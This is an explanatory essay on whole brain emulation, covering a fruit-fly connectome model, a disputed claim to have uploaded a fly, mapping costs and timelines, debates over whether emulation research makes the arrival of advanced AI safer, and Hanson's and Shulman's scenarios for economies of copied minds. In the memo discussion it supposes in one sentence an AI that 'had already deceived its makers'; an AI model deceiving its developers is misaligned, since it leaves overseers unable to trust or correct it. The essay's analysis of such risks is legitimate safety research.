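Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in a connected neuron by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. This change fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at almost the same time to make a resting neuron fire.

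Only the wiring and synapse counts came from this fly's brain. Machine learning predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same voltages and time constants, which they took from earlier fly research. The 0.275 millivolts was the only value they were free to set. They also assumed that neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and left out hormones, hunger, cell shapes, and the direct electrical connections called gap junctions. Since the model treats all cells alike except for excitation and inhibition, it doesn't seem to meet the survey's minimum for an emulation.

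The model still predicted a good deal about how flies feed. The researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This neuron fired in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and did the same in living flies. Of the 11 types that the model predicted would make flies extend the proboscis, 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

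Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test agreed with experiment. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a type of neuron affects the proboscis, and most types don't. The model was right about 95% of the time on these, but guessing "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. On the other predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

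The errors had identifiable causes. One type of neuron triggers feeding in real flies, probably by quieting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, the second neuron was already silent, so quieting it had no effect. Another type appears to work through slow chemical signals that the model omits. Results may also depend on the model's settings. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reports that a modified version fully reproduced 8 of the original paper's 13 benchmark results, partly reproduced 3, and failed to reproduce 2.

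### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the accuracy of the underlying brain model as 95%. *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, points out that this figure does not appear in the original paper. It matches the share of correct answers in the proboscis experiment, which tested a single movement.

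Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published days after the video, was much more cautious. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events such as touching sugar into spikes in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. It translates this activity into simple instructions for the body, such as go forward or turn left, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects each movement. Eon called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

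In a real fly, the nerve cord turns such commands into steps. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that Eon left out the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons. It argues that a short script that made the body groom when dusty and feed when it touched sugar would have produced much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with what her team called a digital sphinx. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained a network between them until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that even a random network might make Eon's fly walk. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to say that this was not a full copy of a fly. The connectome may still have contributed something, but we can't tell what from the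 video, because Eon did not report the same test with scrambled wiring.

Two later preprints did make that comparison. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map that includes the nerve cord and did not train the network. They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and 7 met every criterion. In a simulated body, their fly reached 95% of odour sources, but only 18% when they rewired the network. This looked like strong evidence that the wiring itself could guide behaviour.

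Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, then rebuilt the experiment and found a different explanation. A hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger. The network affected steering only through one number, which set the rule's strength and direction. Without the rule, the fly did no better than one wandering at random. When the number was held constant, a fly with scrambled wiring found food about as often as one with real wiring. The rebuilt version scored lower than the original, and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, so the finding needs checking against the original code.

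Muñoz Arias also simulated the complete nervous systems of two flies, one female and one male. The wiring alone produced reflexes, such as resisting a push on a leg, and signals that could command a trained flight controller. It didn't produce coordinated walking or stable flight.

### What a connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse would take up to 17 years. It expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. According to the Asimov Press essay that reports these figures, the whole project could now be done in about five years for $100 million.

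The estimates differ mainly because of proofreading, which made up at least about 96% of Wellcome's total, or $100 to $300 a neuron. The lower estimate relies on three newer techniques. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Protein labels give neurons distinct colours, which makes their branches easier to follow. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, does much of the proofreading.

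Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, so the $100 million is a forecast. It implies about $1.40 a neuron, whereas recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 a neuron. At the zebrafish rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's proofreading range. PATHFINDER's reported speed is 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or five years with 150 copies running continuously. This is feasible if the copies need little human help, but if a person had to supervise each one, wages could exceed the budget.

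The survey's short summary uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, which would be enough if the cost fell to about $1.20 a neuron. The summary's chart projects around $1 by 2030. But human brains contain more tissue per neuron than mouse brains, so scaling up the $100 million mouse estimate by volume gives a higher figure, between $220 billion and $360 billion. Both the budget and this estimate cover only the wiring, not recordings of living brains.

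### When emulation might arrive, and what it would take to understand

The first whole brain emulation will probably be of a fly or a zebrafish larva. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, an American research centre, reported estimates of three to eight years for both, and a few decades for a human. Asimov Press also expects human emulation within the next few decades. In 2014 Sandberg simulated when emulation might arrive, based on guesses about funding, scanning and computing. Assuming emulation is possible at all, he estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2059, and a 50% chance that it would arrive between 2047 and 2074.

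The recent estimates come from people who work on emulation, and the evidence from flies is a reason to expect delays. Much more capable AI could bring the dates forward, but it would help some steps more than others. Software already does most of the tracing, while researchers must still raise animals and record them in real time.

Engineers may not need to understand intelligence as a whole to copy it, just as someone can build an emulator for an old games console without knowing how to play the games. But the emulator's builder does need to know how the console's circuits work, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge of brains.

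Minnick and colleagues ran into this problem with smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the neurons in a region that stores memories of smells. In their model it activated 68%, and the region stayed active even after the odour was gone. They fixed this by reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of what the wiring implied. They could make this correction only because other biologists had already measured the region's activity in living flies. Nobody has such measurements for most of the human brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from getting them.

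Emulating a human brain will therefore probably require good general rules for predicting how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. These rules would fall well short of a theory of the mind. But researchers would have to work them out before they could run the first human emulation, and AI developers could use them too.

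## Whether emulation research makes the arrival of AI safer

Some people who fear advanced AI hope that emulated people will arrive first. Engineers could copy an emulated person and perhaps run the copies faster than a living brain, so a few careful researchers might become thousands working out how to build AI safely. In a bolder version of the plan, an emulated person becomes the first superintelligence. Bostrom weighed these hopes in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has published a list of considerations adapted from that chapter. Three favour emulation. People might understand an emulation better than an AI designed from scratch, because they have long experience of human minds. An emulation might also have human motives. Finally, people could see emulation coming, which would give them time to prepare.

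### Understanding and warning

Experience with people would help much more in judging an emulation's behaviour than in interpreting the activity of its simulated brain. A manager who knows an engineer well may notice when she is hiding something, and might notice the same in her emulation. The software could record the state of every simulated neuron, but nobody can read a person's intentions from such a record.

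AI developers have a similar problem with language models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, a user of the LessWrong forum, argues that they are still better placed than emulation developers, because they can see more of what happens inside their systems and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them. Testing costs support this view. By the memo's central estimate, running one emulation for an hour would cost about $40,000, so a thousand one-hour tests would cost $40 million. At its prices for a leading language model, a thousand 2,000-word answers would cost less than $100.

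The claim about warning is stronger. Researchers will almost certainly emulate worms and flies before people, and emulating a person would be hard to hide. According to the memo, scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 specialised microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. But these signs would warn only of emulation. A small company could use something it learned from a map of a mouse brain to build an AI, without doing any scanning itself. The warning would also be much shorter if advanced AI came first and did most of the research. In that case, djbinder expects human emulation to take at least another six months, and probably more than a year.

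### Whether human motives would survive

An emulation has the original person's motives only if the copy is accurate. The memo distinguishes how a neuron responds from moment to moment, which biologists understand fairly well, from how its connections change over hours and days, which they don't. Most existing models keep the connections fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave like the original for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories.

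Mistakes in the rules for how an emulated brain changes could alter its personality. Patients can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical changes, such as those caused by sedatives and antidepressants, can noticeably affect memory and emotion. For this reason, djbinder warns that an emulated person might be effectively drunk or insane. The comparison is also slightly reassuring, since most people who take antidepressants keep their values. A mildly altered copy of a decent person might still be much easier to trust than an AI with unfamiliar goals.

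Speed and copying add further problems. According to the memo, early emulations would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, so a year in the outside world would feel like five years to them. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily last in such a strange environment, and points out that people can be selfish and cruel to begin with. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Suppose ten of the first 1,000 emulated people are willing to double their number every month and the rest refuse. After seven months there are 1,280 copies of the ten, more than everyone else combined, even though nobody has changed their mind. The cost of hardware would slow this at first.

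Self-modification is the most dangerous step, because making someone far more intelligent changes the brain much more than any drug does. djbinder thinks the effects would probably be harder to predict than those of changing an AI when engineers control its design. The case for human motives is therefore most convincing for a faithful, unaltered copy running at a modest speed, and least convincing for an emulation that has made itself superintelligent, which the bolder plan requires.

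### Neuromorphic AI and a second transition

Even if emulations would be fairly safe, trying to build them might not be. Bostrom's first objection is that the research could produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain, before it produces an emulation. Emulation requires knowing the general rules of neuron behaviour, and AI developers could use those rules without copying any particular person's brain. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds. One reason to agree is that developers might copy a mechanism that works without knowing why, and the resulting AI would not have a human's motives. But developers don't fully understand today's leading AI either, since they train it on data instead of designing its inner workings by hand, so the difference in safety is probably smaller than it seemed in 2014.

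His second objection is that successful emulation research might lead to two dangerous transitions. Emulations may be less capable than other forms of AI, so people would still have a reason to build those, and humanity would have to survive both transitions. If superintelligent AI came first and went well, it could help people introduce emulation safely. The order matters for the same reason as in Bostrom's example of superintelligence and nanotechnology.

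Researchers were already debating whether speeding up emulation would lead to safer AI or to neuromorphic AI in 2011, at a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up the discussions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepted that a world with emulations would not be stable. She suggested that emulations might still help people build safe AI, which would make the second transition less dangerous than it would be without them.

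This reply assumes that emulation would help safety researchers more than it would help the people building AI. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects people with biologically enhanced intelligence to do better work both on making AI safe and on making it powerful, which would leave the overall situation much the same. The same could happen with emulated researchers. Salamon's reply is more persuasive if one cautious project controls the first emulations and can choose whom to copy. If several competing companies have them, each will have a reason to copy its best AI engineers.

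### A worked example

Invented figures can show how the two objections combine. Suppose AI would carry an existential risk of 20% if nobody made a special effort to develop emulation. A large research programme would give emulation a 10% chance of coming first. If it did, emulation would carry a risk of 5%, and emulated researchers would then cut the risk from the AI that followed to 12%. The chance of surviving both would be 0.95 × 0.88, or 83.6%, so the combined risk would be 16.4%.

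The programme would also create a chance, x, that neuromorphic AI comes first, with a risk of 30%. In all other cases nothing changes. The total risk is then:

0.10 × 0.164 + x × 0.30 + (0.90 − x) × 0.20 = 0.1964 + 0.10x

If x is zero, the programme lowers the risk from 20% to 19.64%. If x is above 3.6%, the programme raises the risk. With these figures, the programme does more harm than good if its chance of producing neuromorphic AI first is more than about a third of its chance of producing emulation first. Spending more money would not help if it increased both chances by the same proportion.

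The result depends heavily on how much emulated researchers reduce the risk of the second transition. The table shows how the result changes when that figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Risk of AI after emulation | Combined risk if emulation comes first | Chance of neuromorphic AI above which the programme does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 12% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
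| 16% | 20.2% | Harmful at any chance |
| 20% | 24.0% | Harmful at any chance |

Emulated researchers would have to cut the second risk from 20% to about 15.8% just to offset the danger of emulation itself. In this example, someone who expects them to speed up AI as much as they make it safer should oppose the programme even if neuromorphic AI is impossible.

### Why partial progress might do harm

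Bostrom gave a doubtful "no" to funding emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a more recent post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes much more firmly that the research does harm by default. The author thinks a true human emulation would be well worth the danger, because it might become more intelligent by modifying itself and then prevent unsafe AI. The author's concern is the earlier stage, when researchers can reproduce some of the mechanisms that make people intelligent but are still far from reproducing a person.

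Researchers will reproduce some parts of the brain much sooner than others, because the parts differ greatly in size, complexity and how easy they are to observe. AI developers can use each part as soon as it is available, and they have the most experience in turning such knowledge into capable systems. The author therefore thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, and that a programme that makes progress is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

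The author considers several ways to avoid this and rejects them all. Emulation researchers could use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, training the unknown parts until the whole system performs well. But it is easier to find something that works than to find what a human brain does, so the result might act like a particular person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. It would also show AI developers how to do the same. A secret project would have to keep an enormous amount of work from leaking for many years. Even if researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, this would not be safe, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of the cortex and train it.

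One commenter replied that these leaks hardly matter because AI companies are making rapid progress without them. In the commenter's view, the companies will build superintelligent AI unless governments ban its development, and if governments do ban it, emulation is the safest thing to fund. The post's author answered that a ban would be hard to maintain if new ways of building AI kept appearing, and that emulation research would produce some of them. The author added that relying on emulation to rescue humanity only makes sense if human brains can do something important that AI cannot, and that building an emulation means putting that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it.

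This argument is strong for an emulation meant to outperform AI, but weaker for one that people want because they trust it. An emulated judge or inspector could be useful without any ability that AI lacked, so building one might give AI developers little they didn't already have.

### Byrnes's case for mapping connectomes

Byrnes accepts that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably produce dangerous AI first, but he thinks some of the work, particularly mapping connectomes, would do more good than harm. He made this case in his 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* and defended it in the discussion under the net-harm post.

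He divides the brain into two systems. In his view, the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and this is the part that would help someone build powerful AI. The same patterns recur throughout the cortex, so small laboratories can study them without a map of the whole brain. They have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment, so it reveals little about how the brain learns.

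The other system, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, underlies innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand groups of neurons with different functions. He estimates that biologists work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A connectome would show which ones to study first. If researchers learned what makes people care about each other, they might be able to give an AI similar motives. AI developers would have less use for this knowledge, because they can make a system more capable without understanding the source of human kindness.

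The post's author agrees that connectomics is probably safer than other emulation research, and says that the argument applies mainly to projects that aim at a complete emulation. But the author expects a published connectome to make it significantly easier to emulate part of a brain. Somebody could, for example, greatly enlarge a model of a mouse's cortex and train it. The author also doubts that research which avoids the central workings of intelligence can explain what values are, or that funders can tell the few safe projects from the many that only sound safe.

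They also disagree about how much time there is. The author thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away and hopes that treaties and social pressure can delay it further. Byrnes thinks it will probably arrive sooner and doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research worldwide. He is therefore willing to accept a small chance of speeding it up for the sake of progress on safety. He hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040 or 2050, and thinks that people working on AI safety during a long pause would need the data too. His argument seems sound if his division of the brain is roughly correct. If learning and motivation are more closely connected than he thinks, the same map would help researchers understand both.

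### The 2026 memo on competitiveness and trust

Unlike both sides of that exchange, the memo treats emulation research as mostly irrelevant to the arrival of AI, because emulation will come too late and cost too much. Its author expects AI that matches people at most intellectual work within twenty years, probably within five to ten. For human emulation, the memo quotes an Asimov Press estimate of the late 2040s, which could be off by 20 to 50 years.

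The cost estimate is based on how much computer memory an emulation needs. One that could learn would need several thousand terabytes to store the state of its synapses. That would take between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for AI a few years ago, with a central estimate of 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, which is 40 times the memo's assumed rate for a senior professional. The same chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

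Engineers might make emulations much cheaper by training a smaller network to imitate one. The memo cites a separate estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes about a thousandth of the computation that a detailed simulation requires. A saving that large would cut the cost of running an emulation for an hour to $40, less than a professional's hourly wage. But the smaller network might not stay faithful to the person over months or years, and AI developers could use the cheaper chips too. Emulations would therefore have to be valuable for some quality that only a particular person has.

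The memo considers three such uses. The first is to copy people whom everyone trusts. Scanning would kill them, and djbinder doubts that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy under such unusual conditions. The second is to improve an emulation until it is superintelligent, which would work only if everyone else stopped improving AI in the meantime. The third is to study an emulation as an example of human values, but researchers can already learn about human values from living people and language models trained on human writing. I find the second and third objections convincing. The strength of the first objection depends on the alternative, because even an unreliable copy of a trusted person might be better than an AI that had already deceived its makers.

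The memo's estimate also weakens another argument for emulation. Some advocates think it unrealistic to expect the world to cooperate on a perfectly safe AI, or an AI that learns and adapts to keep the goals its makers gave it. They point out that people already live among other minds as intelligent as their own, none of which can easily dominate the rest. They argue that emulation would preserve this balance by letting human minds improve along with AI. But the balance requires the two sides to be roughly equal, and if the memo is right, AI systems would outnumber emulated people by more than a thousand to one on the same amount of hardware.

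### What $100 million would buy

Emulation could still matter if governments agreed to a moratorium on more advanced AI and maintained it long enough for people to finish and use emulations. The memo estimates the value of spending $100 million on emulation research before such a moratorium as follows.

1. The money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. This is so little because AI would later redo most of the work.
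2. Nine days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during them. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes 12 months to develop, the probability of this is about 0.3h × exp(−12h). It is highest, at 0.9%, when h is one in twelve. The memo uses 0.3%, since the true value of h is unlikely to be the ideal one.
3. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit a moratorium. Together these give 1%.
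4. If both are true, having emulations before the moratorium collapses would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 and 0.10 gives a reduction in existential risk of 3 in a million. At that rate, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.003 percentage points. The first $10 million would do about five times as much good per dollar, and djbinder thinks a grant of that size might be worthwhile.

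The memo also estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days, and calls this essentially negligible. But the estimated benefit is also tiny, so even this small loss of time could outweigh it. Suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the estimated benefit. On these figures, the spending does more harm than good if an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

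More optimistic assumptions reverse that result. Setting the two chances in the third step at 50% and 30% gives a benefit of 45 in a million, about twice the harm. None of these inputs is a measurement. The memo calls its framework deliberately stylized, and its figures for hardware and for the effect on AI were produced with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The calculation is most useful for showing that advocates of emulation would have to establish both that emulations would make people safer in a way nothing cheaper could and that a moratorium would last long enough for anyone to build them.

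### Whether the spillover worry still holds

The estimate of 0.8 days is based on how little AI has taken from neuroscience. In the memo's appendix, djbinder lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, and judges how much each owed to research on the brain. Only two owed it a great deal: the original idea of a neural network, which djbinder dates to 1958, and a 1989 design for recognising images. Another five had a weak connection. The other 13 had none, including the transformer, the design that most language models use. On this basis, djbinder attributes about 3% of future AI progress to neuroscience on average, but considers zero the most likely figure.

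The list is informative about the past, but it can't settle what a successful emulation programme would do. The net-harm post's author thinks AI developers have borrowed so little from neuroscience because it has not yet advanced far enough to offer them much. If so, a programme that came close to emulating a person would be unlike anything in the record. Some investors seem to expect useful results sooner. The post describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding whose researchers want to find the brain's core algorithm. The memo allows for such a breakthrough by supposing a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years. The average gain would be one year per decade, and the memo's author considers even that generous.

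Emulation research probably has the most potential for both good and harm if current AI methods stall. Emulation would then have time to come first, but AI developers would also be looking for new ideas, and the brain is the obvious place to find them. A moratorium that covered large AI systems but left small-scale research alone would have a similar effect. If current methods instead lead to superintelligent AI within ten years, the spillover into neuromorphic AI will add little, and emulation will arrive too late to help.

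In the worked example, this means x is likely to rise along with the chance of emulation first, and the ratio between them determines whether the net effect is positive or negative. Byrnes's distinction suggests that studying the parts of the brain that produce motives before the parts that learn would improve that ratio. The fly connectome offers an early test. If AI developers used it to make their systems learn better, that would be a reason to take the spillover much more seriously.

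## Risks and safeguards in a world with emulated people

An emulated person would be a file, and whoever holds a file can do things with it that nobody can do with a human being. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began exploring the consequences in his 1994 *Extropy* essay *If Uploads Come First* and returned to them in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for an emulated person.

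A company that made enough computers could fill them with copies of trained adults, because a copy needs no childhood or schooling. The same person thinks faster on faster hardware, and at a thousand times human speed she would live through five and a half years in a weekend. Whoever controls the computer can pause her for a decade, or restore her to her state last Monday, with no memory of anything since. If her hardware burns, she can resume from her last backup. Hanson calculated in 1994 that someone thinking 260 times faster than normal could use a body 7 millimetres tall, and that billions of such people could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling.

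### Copying and wages

In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would start with no possessions and perhaps a debt for its hardware, but it could begin work at once. The lawyer may agree if she thinks its life would be worth living on those terms. She has the same reason to accept each later offer, until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept on a copy's behalf.

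Suppose a human lawyer earns $100 an hour and running a copy costs $5 an hour, including loan repayments and the few comforts it demands. Suppose also that wages halve whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. The first copy earns $95 an hour more than it costs, so people make more. Copying stops when the wage reaches $5, and by then there are 400 lawyers for every original one. Each earns 95% less than the original lawyers did, but together they earn 20 times as much. If the cost of running a copy later falls to $2.50, the wage also falls to $2.50 and the number of lawyers quadruples.

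Most people would refuse to be copied on these terms, but copies of a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market. Lenders would look for such people, which would speed up the Darwinian selection Hanson predicted and favour those who valued life even when it was hard.

The argument assumes that human minds are still the cheapest way to do work. Respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave reasons to expect emulation only in the distant future or after AI that matches humans across the board. If such AI comes first, it might push wages below the cost of running a copy, and people would then make copies only for reasons other than profit.

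Hanson thinks ordinary humans could do well in a world with emulated people. They would own the land, shares and loans at the start, so they could stop working and live on their investments, although anyone with only their labour to sell would need help. He would rather tax the copying of emulated people than ban it, since without a worldwide agreement a ban would only move the industry abroad. He also expects emulated people to leave these retirees alone, because both groups would depend on the same laws and banks.

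Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, considered that last hope weak in his review for Econlib (2016). He argued that if thousands of years pass for emulated people in one calendar year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property adds up to about 40% a year, which implies about a hundred generations. At five times human speed, the highest initial speed forecast in the 2026 memo on emulation, the same chance per generation gives a risk of only about 0.1% a year. Caplan doubted that a revolt would happen, because he expected employers to copy docile people.

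### When competition becomes a catastrophe

Low wages alone would not be an existential catastrophe. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until a few centuries ago without ruining humanity's prospects. Bostrom nevertheless lists competition among large numbers of machine minds as one way an advanced civilisation could lose most of its value, citing Hanson's 1994 essay. He calls this "ephemeral realization", in which a civilisation starts well but cannot stop itself from getting steadily worse.

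Bostrom explained how this could happen in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). Employers could adjust an emulated worker's mood with the software equivalent of drugs or surgery, so her happiness would depend on which mood was most productive. That might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy might be close to paradise, or it might be anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. Further changes could make the workers less and less human until they no longer had experiences at all. A company that refused to make these changes would lose business to one that made them, and if no authority could restrain them all, nobody could reverse the process.

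Hanson replies that emulated workers need not suffer hunger, illness or exhaustion, and that poverty hurts less when most other people are poor too. He also says employers rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers today. Caplan answers that this is because today's workers can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked very hard under threat of execution. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that the first people scanned will be volunteers who expect decent treatment, because scanning would kill them, unless somebody scans them by force. This gives the first generation some protection, but a volunteer cannot enforce the bargain after her death, and her copies may belong to somebody else by then.

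Bostrom and Hanson also largely discuss different periods. Hanson describes people who are still recognisably human, in an era he thinks might last only a calendar year or two. Bostrom is more worried about where the changes lead. Hanson gives grounds for this worry in his own essay, where he predicts that selection will remove any spending on "frills" that doesn't pay for itself in the long run.

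A law could slow the process by forbidding anyone to run a copy on less than, say, $10 an hour. In the lawyer example, copying would then stop at 100 lawyers for each original instead of 400, and each would have twice as much to live on. But the profession would earn only half as much in total, so a country with such a law could fall behind one without it. The law would need either agreement between countries or a country with a large enough lead to absorb the lost income.

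### Copies that agree to be deleted

Some emulated people might not mind dying if their copies lived on. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that groups of such people could outcompete everyone else. He called a group a superorganism if its members were willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive.

A superorganism's simplest advantage is that it could store a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Ordinary people are tired or distracted for much of the day and sleep for a third of it. If using fresh copies tripled the work done on the same hardware, an hour's worth of legal work would cost $1.67 to produce instead of $5. Competition would lower the price to match, and lawyers who refused deletion could no longer pay for their own hardware.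 Superorganisms could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest.

Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion if they were emulated. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she would die. Someone who holds the first view may regard deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

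Hanson was not persuaded, and in *Shulman On Superorgs* he observed that evolution and business have both produced close loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in nations. Copies that specialise in different tasks learn different things, and perhaps nobody will know how to merge what they have learned into one mind. He therefore expected a superorganism that keeps restarting from the same saved person to innovate less. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains. A copy would not need to share anybody's ultimate aims, because it could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. He conceded only that organisations of emulated people might be somewhat larger than today's.

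His objection is convincing for companies, which need new ideas, but less so for guards and inspectors, who mainly need to be trustworthy. Shulman's most important conclusions are about those jobs and could be right even if superorganisms never dominated the economy.

### Inspectors and secret police

Governments often reject arms control inspections because an inspector can also be a spy. Shulman proposed that two rival powers each contribute copies of people they trust to joint monitoring teams. These teams could look at anything in either country, but could send out only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes. Afterwards, the inspectors would be restored to their saved states and forget everything else they had seen. Each side could then open its most secret laboratories without giving its rival a military advantage. If this worked, it could end races to build dangerous weapons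 and restrain the competition that worries Bostrom. But both governments would have to trust the computers, because an inspector whose memory secretly survived on another machine could reveal what they had seen.

The same technique could keep one group in power permanently. A ruler could choose a loyal person, test her in thousands of staged situations, and make enough copies to assign one to every resident. Replacing each copy after a short period of work would keep it from developing doubts. Present-day dictators eventually die, and they depend on soldiers and police who may change sides. An emulated dictator with an emulated police force would have neither weakness. For this reason, 80,000 Hours includes stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes of emulation.

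Deterrence could also fail. In another of Shulman's examples, one country can destroy another by striking first, but retaliation will destroy 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would not attack, but a superorganism might, since it could replace the lost members on new hardware. If its population doubled every month, as Hanson assumes the economy would, it would recover from a tenth of its former size in just over three months, provided enough factories survived.

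Shulman concluded that superorganisms make a world government with bad values more likely and endless competition less likely. Which effect matters more depends heavily on who is copied first, so he recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulated people with great care.

### Theft, war and backups

Computer security matters here as much as weapons do. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their processors, but could destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal. Emulated people would need computing time both to live and to work. An army that conquers a province gets a hostile population and damaged factories, whereas a state that hijacked a tenth of its rival's processors could immediately run its own engineers and soldiers on them. A rival that feared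 this would have a reason to attack first.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured developing emulation openly, which they thought would make it safer if computers were secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they were not. They also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had made a similar point in 1994, adding that delay would increase inequality. If hardware were already cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people emulated might take almost every job before anyone else could compete.

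The case for haste depends on how much the first emulations cost to run, not on when they arrive. At the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, there would be few of them at first, and governments would have time to respond. If they cost a thousandth as much, a possibility the memo also considers, governments would lose most of that time. Haste would also give AI developers earlier access to anything useful in the research.

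Despite these dangers, emulation would make humanity more resilient. Emulated people could not catch biological viruses, and they would not need food. If a nuclear war or volcanic eruption darkened the sky for years and crops failed, they could run on nuclear power. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would not be extinct if they survived. But they would need to be able to run power stations and chip factories without biological humans. Otherwise, a pandemic that killed the engineers would eventually stop the computers too.

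Emulated people would also have their own weaknesses. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that Hanson expects them to crowd into a few giant cities, which a few large bombs could destroy. Distant backups would help. If three archives each had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But if all three ran the same software, and an attacker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using a flaw in it to erase everything, losing all three that way would be a thousand times more likely than losing them to bombs. Backups therefore protect best when they are offline and use different systems.

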